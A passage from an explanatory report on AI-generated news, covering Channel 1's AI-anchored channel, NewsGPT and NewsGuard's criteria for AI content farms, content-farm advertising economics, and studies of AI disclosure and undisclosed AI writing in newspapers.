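Like NewsGPT, Channel 1 planned to use AI newsreaders, but it kept people in the process. The producer Scott Zabielski and the entrepreneur Adam Mosam founded the start-up in Los Angeles, and it released a 22-minute demonstration in December 2023. According to Inquirer Technology's *AI channel will launch in the US in 2024* (2023), journalists would write copy and human editors would handle production, while AI would present the news and help choose the stories. The material would come from freelance reporters, an outside news agency and AI-written reports based on government documents. An icon would mark AI-made images. This plan answers several objections to NewsGPT, since some of the reporting would be original and people would check it.

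Channel 1 took the opposite approach to bias. The Tynan Files, a newsletter, reported that the channel offered liberal and conservative hosts who would deliver the news from their own points of view. Mosam said the company could present the news "from your set of opinions" and still keep to factual reporting. The newsletter predicted that viewers would stay in their bubbles. Viewers would at least know the slant of the host they picked. But a host can mislead with accurate facts by choosing only the convenient ones, so editors would have had to check the selection of facts as well as their accuracy.

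It is unknown whether they could have done so, because the full service seems never to have launched. Channel 1 first planned to launch by the end of 2023, according to TV Technology's *Startup to Use Generative AI to Create ‘Personalized News Network’*. By December the target was February 2024, on free streaming services such as Tubi and Crackle, according to NewscastStudio's *Channel 1 launches AI-generated news* (2023). *The first 247 AI news channel finally goes live* (Griffin, 2024) reported in January that the channel had launched, but only the demonstration had appeared. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker then gave the date as "later this year", and the television trade event Content Americas still listed the network as "upcoming" in its programme for January 2025. A press release from an investor, *AiNews.com Works With Two More AI Platforms*, mentions an early funding round in September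 2024. There is no public record of a full launch or a closure.

### Levy's later position

In a podcast interview that COVER published on 17 April 2024, Levy still described traditional journalism as inherently biased and NewsGPT's output as unbiased, but he too now expected AI to work alongside human journalists and help them with real-time fact-checking. An undated promotional text for NewsGPT on Media Update, a South African media site, also recommends AI as a complement to human journalism and praises people's critical thinking and investigative skills. Roberts's review ends with almost the same sentence, and it is unclear which came first.

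This is a large concession. At its launch, NewsGPT claimed that its news was unbiased because it had no reporters. If reporters improve AI news, leaving them out makes it worse, and the company needed another reason to call its stories unbiased. But Levy was talking about the future of journalism, and NewsGPT does not seem to have changed its own practice. Six months after the interview, Roberts found it still presenting itself as a bias-free channel with no reporters.

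## Was NewsGPT an AI content farm?

NewsGPT probably wasn't an AI content farm under NewsGuard's definition, because it openly said that AI wrote its stories. NewsGuard uses the term for sites that publish largely AI-generated news without significant human oversight, look human-written and don't clearly disclose their use of AI. NewsGPT still shared some of these sites' worst practices, and the definition doesn't cover whether a site's stories are true.

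### How a content farm makes money

A content farm is a low-quality website that publishes large numbers of articles to attract advertising money. Most of that money comes from programmatic advertising, in which software auctions the ad space on a page when a reader opens it. Advertisers often don't choose the site. Their bids depend more on the reader than on the page, so the same person can see a bank's ad on a newspaper's website and again on a site full of dubious health advice. To join, a site owner only has to paste in some code from a company such as Google.

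Each page earns very little. Web ads cost about $1.21 per thousand impressions in early 2023, according to industry benchmarks that Gizmodo Australia reported. An impression is one showing of one ad, so an article with five ads and 200 readers brings in $1.21, before the ad companies take their share. A site that paid a freelancer $20 for the article would need about 3,300 readers to recover the cost, but only nine if a language model wrote it for five cents. Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, compared the AI sites to the Macedonian content farms of a few years earlier and said the new ones cost even less to produce.

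With costs this low, it pays to publish as much as possible. *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, 2023), a NewsGuard report, found that World-Today-News.com published about 8,600 articles in one week of June 2023, or roughly 1,200 a day, compared with about 150 at The New York Times. The report also found 393 ads for 141 major brands on 55 AI-written sites. Google's ad service delivered 356 of them, although Google's rules bar its ads from pages with "spammy automatically-generated content".

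The report did not estimate how much the sites earned. MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers* cites an advertisers' association's estimate that big brands were spending $13 billion a year on all "made-for-advertising" sites, whether written by people or AI.

AI-written articles are cheap, but they seem to have trouble attracting readers. The Australian university UTS (2026) describes research by Graphite, a search-optimisation company, which found that about half of new online articles were AI-generated but that AI had written only 14% of those ranked in Google's search results. Some operators get around this by rewriting real journalism so that it appears in Google Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Others may prefer to buy a site that readers already know. Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and turned them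 into AI content mills. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that it stopped publishing in September 2026 after an investigation by Futurism.

### NewsGuard's count

NewsGuard published its first count on 1 May 2023, two months after NewsGPT's launch. In *Rise of the Newsbots*, Sadeghi and Arvanitis (2023) identified 49 sites in seven languages that AI appeared to have written entirely or mostly. NewsGuard's analysts searched for phrases that chatbots produce when they refuse or fail a request, such as "as an AI language model". They then checked each site for more of these phrases and ran its articles through GPTZero, a classifier that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

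All 49 sites had published at least one such message. One headline on CountyLocalNews.com began "Death News : Sorry, I cannot fulfill this prompt". A mistake like this is good evidence that a chatbot wrote the article and that nobody read it before publication. Bloomberg reviewed the sites independently and found that none disclosed using chatbots, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Have Been Used to Create Dozens of News Content Farms* (2023). Most did not spread misinformation.

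The count rose to 125 by 19 May, when NewsGuard (2023) also published its criteria, and to 217 by late June. By the end of the year it was 614, according to a NewsGuard review quoted by the research blog beSpacific. In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that it had found 3,006 sites and that the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month.

The most recent count, published on 23 June 2026, is 3,749 sites in 16 languages (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*). That is 743 more than a little over three months earlier, or about 220 a month, well below the rate NewsGuard had announced. New farms may be appearing more slowly, or the analysts may have a backlog.

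These counts are not directly comparable because NewsGuard changed how it finds sites. In 2023, as Brewster and colleagues acknowledged, it could usually find a site only if the site had published an error message, so it missed farms that cleaned up their text. The system it announced in 2026 uses a detector from Pangram Labs to analyze the writing itself, and analysts then review the results and remove false positives. This system can catch sites that never published an error message, so some of the growth since 2023 must come from better detection, though it is unclear how much.

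The definition also varies somewhat. NewsGuard's March 2026 announcement lists only three criteria, omitting the lack of human oversight, but Sadeghi and colleagues still included that criterion on the tracker five days later. Without it, a local newspaper that published a lot of carefully edited but unlabelled AI text could count as a content farm.

NewsGuard's list is also far from complete. By July 2026 the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had identified more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, according to *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). Fewer than 300 operators ran most of them, so counting sites greatly overstates the number of businesses. Not all farms exist for advertising revenue. NewsGuard has linked 358 of the sites on its list to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation.

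NewsGuard sells this data to advertisers, who use it to keep their ads off the sites. Outsiders can't easily check the count, because NewsGuard supplies the full list only on request.

### NewsGuard's criteria and NewsGPT

A site must meet all four of NewsGuard's criteria to appear on the tracker. NewsGPT met two of them by its own account. One requires clear evidence that AI produces a substantial part of the content, and NewsGPT said that AI produced all of it. Another requires strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. NewsGuard usually relies on leftover error messages for this, and Annie Lab reported none on NewsGPT. But the company had admitted that it had no human fact-checkers, which is better evidence than an error message.

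NewsGuard also asks whether an average reader could assume that people wrote the site, because of its layout, a generic name or other features typical of news sites. NewsGPT probably does not meet this criterion, though it is the closest call. Its articles had headlines, pictures and bylines like any newspaper's, and somebody who followed a link to a single story might not have noticed anything unusual. But the byline was "AI Bot V27", and the site's name pointed to AI. The farms are made to look as if people write them. They have names like Daily Business Post, and one, AlaskaCommons.com, credited 108 articles in one day to an apparently invented writer called Ingrid Taylor.

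The remaining criterion is that the site does not clearly disclose its use of AI. NewsGPT doesn't meet it, since AI authorship was its main selling point. The pictures are a partial exception, because the site printed invented faces of real suspects without a warning. But the criterion concerns the site's content in general, so the pictures probably don't change the result.

NewsGuard does not seem to have commented publicly on NewsGPT. Annie Lab's June 2023 analysis mentioned that NewsGuard had identified 166 AI-generated sites, but did not say that NewsGPT was one of them. NewsGuard's search for error messages could easily have missed NewsGPT. The full list would show whether NewsGuard's analysts ever counted it.

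NewsGPT's business also differed from a typical content farm's. Five stories a day is far too few to earn much at $1.21 per thousand impressions, and there is no public record of how the company made its money.

Its stories had more in common with the farms'. In May 2023 NewsGuard criticised the farms for presenting old events as new, as NewsGPT did with the earthquake in Turkey and Syria. NewsGuard's report "Plagiarism-Bot?" covered 37 sites that used AI to repackage mainstream journalism without credit. One of the original 49 farms, BestBudgetUSA.com, mostly summarised or rewrote CNN articles, as NewsGPT often did. But dozens of its articles carelessly included a chatbot's offer to summarise the story, followed by a link to CNN's original, which gave CNN more credit than NewsGPT usually did.

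### What disclosure does for readers

NewsGPT falls outside the definition mainly because it was open about using AI, which raises the question of how much that openness helps readers. In *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland. They ran it in May 2024, so it concerns the models of that time.

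Each participant read two excerpts of up to 150 words about Swiss politics. One group read articles by journalists at the public broadcaster SRF. Another read ChatGPT's rewrites of the full articles, and a third read articles that ChatGPT had written from only the headline and opening summary. Participants rated the excerpts for expertise, readability and credibility without knowing how they had been produced. The three groups' ratings were almost identical, and the researchers could rule out average differences of more than 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

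The researchers then told the participants where the articles came from and asked whether they wanted to keep reading. Those who had read the AI versions were keener to continue than the control group, by 0.57 points for the rewritten articles and 0.70 for the fully generated ones. But they were no more willing to read AI-generated news in future. Gilardi and colleagues think the extra interest probably came from curiosity.

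The ratings are more worrying for a service like NewsGPT, because readers found the fully generated articles as credible as SRF's reporting even though ChatGPT had to supply most of the details itself. The credibility score measured whether an article seemed fair, objective or biased, not whether it was true. Even so, if readers can't tell the two kinds of article apart, they are unlikely to notice a well-written error such as NewsGPT's figures for Chinese growth.

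The experiment can't show how a label affects those judgements, because participants learned about the AI only after rating the articles and did not rate them again. Other studies that Gilardi and colleagues review suggest that labels often reduce trust, though not always. Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. Gondwe found in 2025 that clear labels could build trust among readers with good digital skills.

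With a general label like NewsGPT's, readers know to be careful but not which stories are wrong. The label may also put them off the accurate ones. Links to sources would have been more useful.

Labeling news as AI-made can also drive readers away. In a Swiss survey from 2023, only 29% of respondents said they would read news made entirely by AI, while 55% said they would read news made with its help. A newspaper that uses AI therefore has a reason not to disclose it.

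### Undisclosed AI in newspapers

Many American newspapers seem to publish AI-generated articles. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram's AI detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of AI and human writing. It flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather stories had the highest rate of any subject, at 27.7%.

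The researchers then looked at 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven disclosed that AI had been involved, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on AI. One outlet, Argonaut, consisted entirely of AI-written articles credited to invented reporters. It fits NewsGuard's description much better than NewsGPT does.

These results all depend on Pangram's detector, and the company's chief executive, Max Spero, co-wrote the study. NewsGuard now uses Pangram too, so a flaw in it would affect both sets of figures. But false positives are unlikely to explain the result. Pangram flagged only five (0.1%) of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged fewer than 200 of the newspaper articles, but it flagged about 17,000.

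*Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using three detectors other than Pangram. It tested more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted an article as AI-written only if at least two detectors agreed. In local outlets, the share of opinion pieces written fully by AI was about ten times higher after ChatGPT's release than before. Major outlets changed least. If the share was very small to begin with, it could still be small after a tenfold rise, so this is better evidence that AI writing increased than of how common it became.

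Russell and colleagues also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and five of the human-labelled ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates. NewsGPT had also got statistics and dates wrong. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

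Disclosure and accuracy tests can therefore produce different results for the same site. NewsGPT passes the first, but its article on China's economy, credited to a bot, was wrong and stayed online for months. Very few of the newspapers disclosed their use of AI, yet the researchers found no hallucinated claims in 59 of the 100 AI-generated articles they checked. None of NewsGuard's four criteria covers whether a site's stories are true, so a publisher can avoid the label "AI content farm" by admitting that AI writes everything, even if it leaves errors uncorrected.
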